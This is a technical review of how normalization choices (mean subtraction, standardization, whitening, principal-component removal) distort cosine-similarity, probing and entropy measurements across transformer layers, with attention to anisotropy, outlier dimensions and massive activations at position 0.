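Dividing every vector in a layer by the same constant preserves the arrangement of the tokens, while dividing each vector by its own norm changes it because this removes their differences in length. Neither division affects cosine similarity, but the second can matter for probes. Vigneaux and colleagues worked out which steps of LayerNorm matter for their syntax probe, which applies a linear map to the difference between two words' vectors. The bias cancels in that difference, and the map can reproduce the gain and the mean subtraction, but not the division by the standard deviation, which is different for each token.

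Comparing probes on the raw and normalized streams therefore isolates the effect of each token's vector length. In GPT-2, the probes recovered at most 77.6% of syntax-tree edges from the raw stream and 77.4% from the normalized one. The results differed by more than 1.5 percentage points only at the deepest checkpoints, where the norms grow sharply. For this kind of probe, normalizing hardly affects the location or height of the peak, but it can affect later results.

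Applying **the model's own normalizer** to the stream gives something close to what a block receives. But every block has its own gains, so two layers with identical streams can give different results. Using the final normalizer at every layer, as Mazaheri does, avoids this, but its gains were trained on the last layer's stream and may suit earlier layers poorly.

**Principal components.** The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, and each later one is the direction of most remaining variance. *All-but-the-Top* (2017) proposed subtracting the mean from a set of word vectors and then removing their components along the top few of these directions. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that these directions are removed because they largely encode how common a word is, which arguably has little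 to do with its meaning.

Removing the top components may help a study of word meaning, but it would erase the effect in a study of word frequency. What the top component represents also depends on the sample. *All-but-the-Top* notes that it may represent what news articles have in common if the sample is news headlines, or what tweets have in common if the sample is tweets. A common suggestion is to remove one component per hundred coordinates, or about seven for a stream of 768, but Timkey and van Schijndel got better results in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, by removing only one. Removing the same number at every layer can also take out most of the variance at one layer and little at another, which itself changes the shape of a layer-wise curve.

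**Whitening.** Whitening gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between coordinates. It replaces each centered vector x with Σ^(−1/2)x, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Unlike standardization, it gives the same cosine similarities after any invertible linear change of the stream, including Cain's, so it fully answers Cain's objection. However, it makes directions containing little but noise count as much as the strongest ones.

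In practice, researchers have to leave out the weakest directions. *Opening the AI black box* (2024), which whitens the hidden states of small recurrent networks, ignores directions with a variance below 0.1 because scaling them up causes instability. The same cutoff at every layer of a transformer would make the comparison depend on scale again, since more directions pass it as the stream grows. A cutoff set as a share of each layer's total variance avoids this.

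Whitening can also harm a model trained on the whitened data. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) proves this for models whose first layer is fully connected, starts from weights with no preferred direction, and is trained by gradient descent. Such models can generalize only from information in the data's covariance matrix, and whitening always removes some of that information. A linear probe trained this way meets these conditions, so its accuracy may fall after whitening even if the layer encodes the property well.

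### A worked example

The four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) show how the corrections differ. The cosine similarity of the first two is 0. If every point gets a third coordinate equal to 10, the first two become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine similarity rises to 100/101, or about 0.99. If the third coordinate instead alternates between 10 and −10 from one point to the next, the first two become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, −10), and their cosine similarity is about −0.99.

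| Correction | New coordinate always 10 | New coordinate alternates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| One constant, or each point's own norm | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| RMSNorm with a gain of 0.1 on the new coordinate and 1 on the others | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Mean subtraction | 0 | −0.99 |
| Standardization | 0 | −0.33 |
| Mean subtraction, then removal of the top principal component | 1, −1 or undefined | 0 |
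| Whitening | 0 | −0.33 |
| Ranks | 0.50 | −1 |

Subtracting the mean solves the problem when the new coordinate is constant, but does nothing when it alternates between 10 and −10, because its mean is already 0. Standardization divides the new coordinate by its standard deviation of 10 and each of the others by 0.71. The first two points become (1.41, 0, 1) and (0, 1.41, −1), with a cosine similarity of −1/3. The alternating coordinate still affects the similarity, but it now has the same variance as each of the others.

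Removing the top principal component works in the alternating case because the new coordinate has by far the most variance. If the coordinate is constant, mean subtraction has already removed it, so removing the top component deletes a direction in the original plane, which the correction was supposed to recover. The remaining points lie on a line, where any two nonzero points have a cosine similarity of 1 or −1.

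Standardization has the opposite weakness. The constant coordinate has a standard deviation of 0, so the researcher must drop it. If it varied between 9.99 and 10.01, standardization would give that tiny variation as much weight as the variation in each original coordinate.

The value of −0.33 is partly an artifact of having so few points. After standardization in the alternating case, all six pairs have a cosine similarity of −0.33, including pairs that were opposite each other in the original plane. The three coordinates are uncorrelated here, so standardization is equivalent to whitening, and whitening n centered points that span n − 1 dimensions always gives every pair a cosine similarity of −1/(n − 1). Whitening a stream with 4,096 coordinates therefore requires well over 4,096 tokens, because with fewer, the result may contain no information about which tokens are similar.

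Rank correlation does badly in the example because there are only three coordinates, so an extreme one can account for half of the correlation. With 768 coordinates, it can account for at most about 0.4%. The outlier's weight after standardization also falls as coordinates are added, to about 1/768 at that width.

Rotating the alternating data by 45° in the plane of the first and last coordinates splits the large variation between those two coordinates. Standardization then gives −0.70 for the first two points instead of −0.33, while whitening still gives −0.33 and removing the top principal component still gives 0. Standardization therefore works best when the dominant variation lies along single coordinates, as it does for outlier dimensions.

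Real outlier dimensions can combine both cases. In the last layer of XLNet, the coordinate with a mean of 180 also varies widely between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted it and found that the remaining coordinates explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosine similarities. Mean subtraction lowered the average similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, but one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar. A mean cosine near 0 is therefore not enough to show that a correction worked. A better test is to delete the few largest coordinates afterward and see whether the similarities change.

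### Which tokens to include

Several of these corrections use a mean or standard deviation over a sample of tokens, so an extreme token in the sample can make them worsen the confound they are meant to remove. Suppose 99 tokens have a norm of 25 and point in unrelated directions, while the token at position 0 has a norm of 3,000 along a direction that the others do not use. The mean of all 100 tokens then has a length of about 30, almost entirely because of position 0. Subtracting it shifts every ordinary token by −30 along that direction. This raises their mean cosine similarity from 0 to about 900 / (900 + 625), or 0.59, so mean subtraction has made them anisotropic.

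Dividing by a constant computed from the whole layer has a similar problem. The root mean square of these 100 norms is about 301, so dividing by it would shrink the ordinary tokens to a length of 0.08. Excluding position 0 before computing anything avoids both problems, and using the median norm as the constant gives some protection against other extreme tokens.

The sample used to compute the mean also determines what subtracting it removes. Mazaheri trained linear probes to identify the language of a passage from prompts with one type of instruction, then tested them on prompts with another. A probe trained on prompts that asked whether the passage contained a question mark was right 21% of the time on prompts that asked the model to continue the passage. After he subtracted each prompt type's own mean, accuracy rose to 68%, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 languages. The prompt format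 had shifted all the activations, which hid a similarity in how the model encoded the languages. In a study of how the model represents prompt format, the same subtraction would remove the effect being studied.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, tested how much normalization choices affect a real result. They computed a score for how much the stream changes across layers in 16 models, and compared it with the value expected if all writes were equally large and unrelated to each other. The score uses centered kernel alignment, which measures similarity between layers and ignores each layer's overall scale. But they first averaged the stream over each passage's tokens, and tokens with very large norms can dominate that average.

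Gahtan and colleagues found that, without correction, the score was below the expected value in 15 models and 17% above it in Gemma-3-12B. Dividing each token by its own norm before averaging moved Gemma's score to 34% below the expected value, and removing the top principal component instead moved it to 31% below. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the norm at position 0 reaches 310 times that of other tokens, dividing by the norm moved the score from 24% below the expected value to 41% below. In OLMo-2-7B, where the norm at position 0 is not unusual, the score stayed 41% below.

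Another test used only the token at position 1, and Qwen3.5-9B went from 41% to 16% below the expected value. This change is weak evidence about the effect of position 0, because the test also replaced the average over a whole passage with a single token that has almost no context. Averaging over every position except 0 would have tested that effect more directly.

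## Word similarity across the layers of BERT and GPT-2

Two studies, from 2019 and 2020, used cosine similarity to compare how successive layers of language models represent words. Both found that late layers look very different from early ones. A 2021 study traced much of the difference to between one and five of the models' 768 coordinates.

### The original findings

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* covers 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2, as well as ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. For each word, Ethayarajh collected the vectors from at least five different contexts and calculated self-similarity, the mean cosine similarity between them. A word that has the same vector in every sentence has a self-similarity of 1.

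Anisotropy makes the raw value hard to interpret. If two uses of "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.95, they seem nearly identical, but if two random words have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the uses of "dog" are unusually far apart. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted an anisotropy baseline, the mean cosine similarity of random words at the same layer:

adjusted self-similarity = self-similarity − mean cosine of random words

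The adjusted value fell with depth in all three models and was close to 0 in the last layer of GPT-2. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest values, even though they have few distinct meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that upper layers produce more context-specific representations, and that the variety of a word's contexts affects its representations more than its number of meanings does.

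However, the subtraction can produce a decline by itself. Suppose every vector is the sum of a part that all words share and an individual part at right angles to it, and all the individual parts are equally long. If the baseline is b and the individual parts of two uses of a word have a cosine similarity of ρ, then:

self-similarity = b + ρ(1 − b)

Subtracting the baseline b leaves ρ(1 − b), which shrinks as b rises even if ρ stays the same. In GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel measured a baseline of 0.61 at layer 2 and 0.89 at layer 12. If ρ were 0.5 at both layers, the adjusted self-similarity would fall from 0.19 to 0.06. Dividing the adjusted value by 1 − b would recover ρ.

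Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tested how well each layer captures word meaning. They gave each word one vector per layer by averaging its activations over many Wikipedia sentences. They ranked 4,917 word pairs from four datasets by cosine similarity and compared the rankings with human ratings. In the 12-layer BERT, agreement was highest in layers 0 to 3 and dropped sharply after that. Other models also did best in roughly the first quarter of their layers.

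The best layer depended on how many sentences went into the averages. On one dataset, the best layer of the 24-layer BERT was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences in total and layer 15 with a million. Bommasani and colleagues inferred that a word's vectors vary more between sentences in late layers, and that averaging over more sentences reduces this variation.

Bommasani and colleagues did not preprocess the vectors, because people who use such models for other tasks generally don't. They did warn about scale in a separate measurement of gender bias. With Euclidean distances, their bias score was 25.9 for GPT-2 and 0.37 for BERT. Cosine similarity reversed the order, giving 0.018 for GPT-2 and 0.031 for BERT. Across BERT's layers, the Euclidean score was highest near both ends of the network, while the cosine score was mostly flat.

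### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

Each coordinate i adds one term, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), to the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia to find each coordinate's contribution to the mean cosine similarity. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the mean.

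They also removed the coordinates that contributed most and recalculated the similarity of every pair. The squared correlation between the new and original similarities, r², is the share of the original variation that the remaining coordinates explain.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
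| BERT, layer 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 61% | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Word2Vec (one vector per word) | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

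The values in the last column may be slightly off for the transformers. Timkey and van Schijndel give identical values for removing three and five coordinates at every transformer layer, which suggests a copying error.

A coordinate can raise the mean cosine without affecting which pairs look most similar. In the last layer of GPT-2, the top coordinate supplies 76% of the mean, but the other 767 coordinates explain 82% of the variation between pairs. The top coordinate must therefore add about the same amount to most pairs' similarity. In layer 11 of BERT, the top coordinate also determines which pairs look similar, and the other coordinates explain less than 5% of the variation. Subtracting the anisotropy baseline would not help there, because it changes every similarity at that layer by the same amount.

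Euclidean distance has the same weakness. In layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2, distances computed without the three highest-variance coordinates explained less than 1% of the variation in the original distances.

Some of the largest values occur at full stops and at position 0. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens at position 0 had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, but the mean among all other tokens was still 0.62. The input sequences were 128 tokens long, so less than 2% of random pairs included a token at position 0. Excluding position 0 would therefore not remove the anisotropy, although it could change which pairs stand out.

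The jump at the end of GPT-2 may also be due to the final LayerNorm. Ethayarajh, like Timkey and van Schijndel, used software from Hugging Face, which returns the last layer's output with this LayerNorm applied and the earlier layers' outputs without it. The LayerNorm's learned gains and biases can enlarge particular coordinates, so the last point on the curve is not directly comparable with the others.

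### What the corrections do to the late-layer decline

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the comparison with human ratings on the same four datasets, using 4,577 of the word pairs and averaging each word's representations over 200 to 500 sentences. They tried four corrections and plotted the average agreement at each layer.

| Correction | Effect on agreement with human ratings | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
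| Standardization | Consistent improvement, the best overall | Early layers of BERT |
| All-but-the-top, with seven components removed | Improvement in general | Last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 stayed poor |
| Mean subtraction only | Substantial improvement in most models | Last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Ranks | Improvement at every layer of every model | Often smaller than with standardization or all-but-the-top |

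After correction, late layers agreed with human ratings at least as well as middle layers did. This is strong evidence against late layers losing information about word meaning. Standardization is reversible as long as every coordinate varies, so it cannot add information about a word. The information must already have been in the late layers, but a few large coordinates dominated cosine similarity and obscured it.

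In the last layer of GPT-2, mean subtraction failed because the high-variance coordinates remained, and all-but-the-top did not help significantly with any number of components removed. Standardization helped, as expected if the extreme variation lies along individual coordinates.

This test uses a word's average vector over hundreds of sentences, so it does not show that a single occurrence in a late layer is equally informative. Bommasani and colleagues found that late layers benefit from more sentences, which suggests that single occurrences there may be noisier, at least as measured by uncorrected cosine similarity.

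In an appendix, Timkey and van Schijndel reran Ethayarajh's analyses after removing the five coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity. Several results changed:

- The mean cosine of random words was never above 0.25 at any layer of any model, and it became similar across models and layers.
- Self-similarity was consistently high at all layers, including in GPT-2 and XLNet, where uses of the same word had previously looked no more alike than random words.
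- The similarity of words within a sentence rose steadily with depth in all the models. Ethayarajh had found that it fell in BERT and was no higher than for random words in GPT-2.

The claim that GPT-2's last layer almost completely loses word identity therefore does not hold up. A word's representations in different contexts may still become somewhat less similar with depth, since self-similarity can decline gently while staying high.

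### Whether the model needs these coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in each of the last four layers. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the model's predicted probabilities. The effect was larger in BERT. Across the models, zeroing these coordinates often changed the predictions more than zeroing ordinary ones, but not in proportion to their effect on cosine similarity.

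Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues found much larger effects in *BERT Busters* (2021). In BERT and similar models, they looked for coordinates whose gains and biases are extreme in the final LayerNorm of many layers. They set those gains and biases to zero throughout the network, which removes the coordinates from every layer's output.

| Model | Loss before | Loss without outlier dimensions | Loss without as many random coordinates |
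|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 12 layers | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

GPT-2 was more robust. Disabling one coordinate in a larger version of the model raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300.

The two studies probably disagree mostly because they changed different numbers of layers. Timkey and van Schijndel changed one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues changed every layer. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the outlier dimensions only in BERT's last layer, the model still worked well, and the loss rose as they included more of the earlier layers. Later blocks seem to rely on these dimensions much more than the final prediction does.

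Neither experiment shows that the coordinates carry much information about words. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two outlier dimensions in BERT after training it on a sentence-similarity benchmark, its score fell by 44 points. Disabling them before training lowered the score by only 1.6 points, so the model could evidently learn to do without them. Setting a coordinate to zero also removes any constant that later blocks depend on. Replacing outlier dimensions with their average values, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did with massive activations, would help distinguish a useful constant from information about the input.

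### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

One explanation for anisotropy is that training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction. A language model learns to lower the probability of every token that does not come next, which includes any given rare token in almost every training example.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested the rare-token explanation on models to which it should not apply. Models that read and predict characters or bytes have no rare words in their vocabulary, but they were at least as anisotropic as ordinary language models. In the speech models, the mean cosine was at least 0.2 at every layer. Most of the image transformers were also anisotropic, although MiT was not and ViT had low mean cosines throughout. Rare tokens therefore cannot be the only cause of anisotropy.

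Godey and colleagues propose that anisotropy helps attention focus on a few tokens. An attention block computes a query vector q and a key vector k for each token. For each token, it scores every token that can be attended to by q·k, then converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. When Godey and colleagues added the same vector to every input of an untrained BERT block, attention became more focused. As BERT models were trained, attention became more focused while the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions.

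The alignment of the averages cannot itself focus attention, though. If q̄ and k̄ are the averages and q′ and k′ are what remains, the score of query i and key j is:

qᵢ·kⱼ = qᵢ·k̄ + q̄·k′ⱼ + q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ

A shared part in the keys has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount, qᵢ·k̄, to all of a query's scores, which does not change the shares. A shared part in the queries can focus attention through q̄·k′ⱼ, which makes all tokens favor the same keys. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that focused attention might be possible without anisotropy.

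They also question whether a shared offset always explains anisotropy, because in some models the norm of the average vector was not significantly correlated with the mean cosine across layers. But the norm of the average vector depends on the scale of each layer, whereas the mean cosine does not. If we first divide every vector by its own norm, the mean cosine of independently drawn pairs equals the squared length of the average vector, so anisotropy in this sense always implies a shared direction. A weak correlation with the norm of the unnormalized average could come from norms that change with depth.

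Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large models in EleutherAI's Pythia family are isotropic, meaning that their vectors are spread evenly around the origin. They attribute this to the final LayerNorm, which is optimized for isotropy during training. A transformer's final output therefore need not be anisotropic. The final LayerNorm acts only after the last block, however, so the residual stream before it could still be anisotropic.

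Word frequency may still play a part. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked token embeddings across training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved within a smaller region than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the average position. The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, whose training data balances languages more evenly. They also found that a few directions estimated from the activations account for an unusually large share of the training gradients and their anisotropy. This could explain why training favors a few directions, but it does not rule out a contribution from attention.

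### Anisotropy in recent models

Recent language models are often as anisotropic as GPT-2. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. The mean cosine of random activations was 0.99 in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B. At the layer they examined, two principal components contained 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 components to reach the same share. The mean cosine alone is therefore not enough to determine which correction a model needs. Subtracting the mean could be enough to correct cosine similarity in OPT-6.7B, but in Qwen3-8B two directions would still dominate it.

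Holmström and colleagues measured how much models share representations between languages, and the results depended on the metric. A metric that keeps only the principal components containing 98% of the variance gave the same score, 0.03, to XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, which learned mostly from English. A metric based on nearest neighbors in the full space gave XGLM 0.44 and OPT 0.15. XGLM was also much better at applying skills learned in English to other languages. Across all 21 models, the nearest-neighbor metric had a rank correlation of 0.90 with this ability, and it was the only one of four metrics whose correlation held after controlling for model size and family.

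A high mean cosine does not always come with a single coordinate that dominates the variance. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares 19 models that turn texts into vectors. In Qwen 2.5-7B, random pairs had a mean cosine of 0.57, and one coordinate held 15% of the variance. E5-large had a higher mean cosine, 0.70, but its top coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance. E5-large could still have a coordinate with a large constant value, which would raise the mean cosine without adding to the variance. Timkey and van Schijndel's split would detect such a coordinate.

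The shape of the curve varies between studies. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which covers Llama models and versions retrained to compare sentences, reports a sharp rise at the second layer, followed by a fall, a stable middle and, in most versions, another rise toward the end. *Shape of learning*, the research institute AIRI's summary of its work on several language models, instead describes anisotropy close to 1 in the middle layers and lower at both ends. Massive activations at position 0 could contribute to the middle peak, since they are largest in those layers.

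Some researchers now routinely correct for anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found a mean cosine of at least 0.74 at every layer of three code models, and subtracted the mean before all comparisons. Outlier dimensions also appear outside text. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found them throughout the speech model wav2vec2, with the most extreme in layers 22 and 23.

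These recent studies measured anisotropy or similarity between languages, not agreement with human ratings of word similarity. They show that the conditions that can make a cosine curve misleading persist in models such as Qwen3 and Llama. They don't show whether standardization would remove a late-layer decline in those models, as it did in GPT-2.

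## The drop in entropy in the middle layers

Matrix-based entropy is a single number that measures how widely all the tokens in a prompt spread out at a given layer, whereas cosine similarity compares tokens two at a time. In many language models, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again toward the output. A single very long vector at position 0 is enough to cause the drop, which some researchers interpret as the model compressing information.

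### Matrix-based entropy

To calculate the entropy, a researcher stacks the activation vectors of a prompt's tokens into a matrix X, with one row per token. The singular values of X, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how far the tokens extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Their squares add up to the total squared norm of all tokens, so each direction has a share pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σ σₖ². The entropy of these shares is:

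H(X) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Four token vectors of equal length at right angles to one another have an entropy of 2 bits, and four that point the same way have an entropy of 0. Rescaling all the tokens in a layer by the same factor does not change the entropy, even if the factor varies with depth. However, each token is weighted by its squared norm, so a token vector 10 times as long as another has 100 times the weight.

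In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured this entropy on Wikipedia text. In Pythia-410M it dropped strongly in the middle layers, and larger Pythia models had more pronounced dips. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT and was flatter in Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. An image model trained to predict the next patch also had a dip. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as an information bottleneck, in which the middle layers of a model that predicts the next item discard detail that doesn't matter for the prediction.

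The comparison with BERT is confounded because BERT differs from Pythia in normalization as well as training. In a post-norm model like BERT, no token's vector can grow to a much larger norm than the rest.

### The norm at position 0

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) plotted the entropy alongside the norm of the BOS token at position 0. They used about 7,500 school mathematics problems and six models from the Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma and Bloom families. In the early layers, the norm typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy fell at the same layer. Within each model, this layer was the same for every input.

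To measure how closely the curves matched, they standardized both and computed the change from each layer to the next. The changes in norm and entropy had a correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. Llama 3 8B was an outlier because its norm at position 0 is already very large at almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate.

The entropy depends on the norm at position 0 relative to the other norms. In Gemma 7B, position 0 starts out with a large norm, and the dip still appears because the other tokens' norms shrink. Toward the end of most models, ordinary norm growth helps the entropy recover by bringing the norm at position 0 to less than 10 times that of the other tokens.

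Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed the first MLP block's write to position 0 in Llama 3 8B, leaving its writes to other tokens in place. The norm at position 0 then stayed at most twice that of other tokens, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning, also disappeared. Normally, 85% to 100% of attention heads gave position 0 at least 30% of their attention on average, but after the intervention none did.

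### How one token limits the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a long enough vector at position 0 must lower the entropy. Let M be its squared norm and R the sum of the squared norms of all other tokens. Let θᵢ be the angle between token i and position 0, and define the alignment as:

α = (1/R) Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ

The alignment is 0 if all other tokens are at right angles to position 0, and 1 if they all lie along its direction. The theorem is:

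σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest sum of the tokens' squared projections onto any one direction. Along the direction of the token at position 0, that token contributes M and the others together contribute αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

With c = M/R, the top direction's share of the total squared norm is at least p = (c + α) / (c + 1). The entropy is highest if the remainder spreads evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the number of nonzero singular values. This gives an upper bound:

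H(X) ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1)

Suppose the vector at position 0 has norm 100 and is at right angles to the vectors of 100 other tokens, each with norm 1. Then M = 10,000, R = 100 and c = 100, so the top direction holds 100/101, or 99%, of the squared norm. The three terms of the bound are 0.014, 0.066 and 0.066, so the entropy is at most about 0.15 bits, compared with a maximum of log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, for 101 tokens.

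If position 0 is at right angles to the rest, the entropy also has an exact formula, in which h(p) stands for the first two terms of the bound:

H(X) = h(p) + (1 − p) · H(other tokens)

In the example, this is 0.08 + 0.0099 · H(other tokens), so any change in the entropy of the ordinary tokens changes the total entropy by only about a hundredth as much. The table gives the results for three arrangements of the 100 ordinary tokens. The cosine of 0.62 in the middle row is the mean that Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2 for tokens at positions other than 0.

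| Arrangement of the ordinary tokens | Entropy with position 0 | Entropy without position 0 | Entropy with every token scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at right angles to one another | 0.15 bits | 6.64 bits | 6.66 bits |
| Every pair with a cosine of 0.62 | 0.11 bits | 3.4 bits | 3.5 bits |
| All identical | 0.08 bits | 0 bits | 0.08 bits |

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give the Llama 3 results in bits, but their plots show normalized entropy, which is usually the entropy divided by its maximum, so the values are probably fractions. As a fraction, 0.02 fits the example, where 0.15 bits is about 2% of the maximum, and 0.5 would mean that the tokens were still fairly spread out after the intervention.

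In Pythia-410M, the bound almost equals the measured entropy in the middle layers. The bound assumes that the ordinary tokens spread out evenly, but when 1 − p is this small, almost any arrangement gives an entropy close to the bound, so the match doesn't show that they do. The entropy in the middle layers mostly reflects the length of one vector. In layers without a massive activation, it depends on how all the tokens are arranged, so the two ends of the curve can reflect the whole prompt.

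Position 0 dominates less in longer prompts. With 1,023 ordinary tokens, and position 0's vector still 100 times as long as each of theirs, the top direction holds about 91% of the squared norm, and the entropy can range from 0.45 to 1.37 bits. This could explain why the other tokens still had an effect in Pythia-410M, where Skean and colleagues found that entropy in the middle layers fell as they replaced more tokens with repeats.

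### Excluding position 0 or normalizing the tokens

The simplest check would be to delete the row for position 0 and recalculate the entropy from the same activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not do this. Their intervention in Llama 3 8B is similar, but it also changes the input to later blocks at every token. Nobody else seems to have published a matrix-based entropy curve with position 0 removed.

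Skean and colleagues offer an indirect hint. They measured the entropy at several points inside each layer and found the strong drop only after the model added a sublayer's output to the residual stream. The values before the addition, including those going into attention, often showed only mild compression. The researchers concluded that the addition filters out noise. But if the values going into attention are the normalized copy of the stream, position 0 has about the same length there as any other token, and the theorem no longer implies low entropy.

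*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) tests normalization most directly, using 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Eliasof measured the effective rank, 2^H, the number of equally strong directions that would give the same entropy H. For each of 19,880 combinations of model and prompt, Eliasof sampled five depths and checked whether the effective rank was lowest at a depth between the first and the last.

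| Preparation of the activations | Lowest value between the two ends | Mean rise in effective rank from the lowest point to the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 7.6 |
| Mean over tokens subtracted | 99.97% | 23.2 |
| Mean subtracted, then every token scaled to length 1 | 91.3% | 15.9 |

The dip therefore remains after normalization in most cases, but this test has two weaknesses. With five depths, the lowest value would fall between the ends 60% of the time if it were equally likely to occur at any depth. Eliasof also subtracted the mean of all tokens before normalizing, so a long vector at position 0 would shift every other token in the same direction. If the 100 ordinary tokens in the earlier example are at right angles to one another, that direction holds about half of the total after normalization, and the effective rank is about 20, compared with about 99 without position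 0.

Two details in Eliasof's results point to massive activations. The figure of 85.7% is 12 out of 14, which would fit a dip whose presence depends only on the model, not the prompt. The lowest rank in Qwen2.5-7B was at about 11% of the model's depth, which is the fourth of its 28 layers. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the MLP block in that layer is one of two that write the model's massive activations.

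A better test would exclude position 0 and any other massive tokens, subtract the mean of the remaining tokens, and then normalize each one. The subtraction is needed because the remaining tokens share an offset, and an offset like GPT-2's can halve the entropy by itself (first table, middle row). If the offset grows and shrinks with depth, excluding the massive tokens alone could still leave a smaller dip.

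### Which layers suit embedding tasks

Skean and colleagues also tested the activations from each layer on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and sentence similarity. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the tests with larger models and found the best scores between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. Both findings are based on task scores, so they would hold even if the entropy dip came entirely from position 0.

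For the same reason, the scores are not evidence that compression makes the middle layers useful. BERT and Mamba also did best at intermediate layers, although neither has a pronounced dip. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models separate texts cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after the entropy has begun to rise. The scores may also be confounded, because nine of the 32 tasks compare sentences, typically by cosine similarity, which a few coordinates can dominate in late layers.

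Researchers don't agree on whether low entropy is a good sign. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) treats layers with high entropy as more informative, so it uses entropy to choose layers for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. It had to choose only from the second half of the network, because the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also had high entropy. *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) regards the drop as a collapse and proposes an architecture with narrower middle layers. A 2-billion-parameter model with this architecture reached a loss of 2.726, compared with 2.751 for a standard transformer. This is a real improvement, but it does not depend on the paper's explanation of the drop.

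*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar drop in a DNA model and considers the layers after it unreliable. The effective rank fell at layer 11, just as the norms of a few tokens rose sharply, and the first token increasingly often had the largest value.

### Where massive activations and attention sinks come from

Sun, Chen and colleagues linked massive activations to attention sinks in 2024, and later work explained how particular blocks produce them. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that an early MLP block acts as a quadratic amplifier. For each affected coordinate k, the block writes approximately:

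F(x)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)²

Here x is the normalized input, λₖ is an unusually large constant, and s is a direction that is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates. An input with a large component along s therefore produces extreme values in all those coordinates. Most tokens have almost no component along s.

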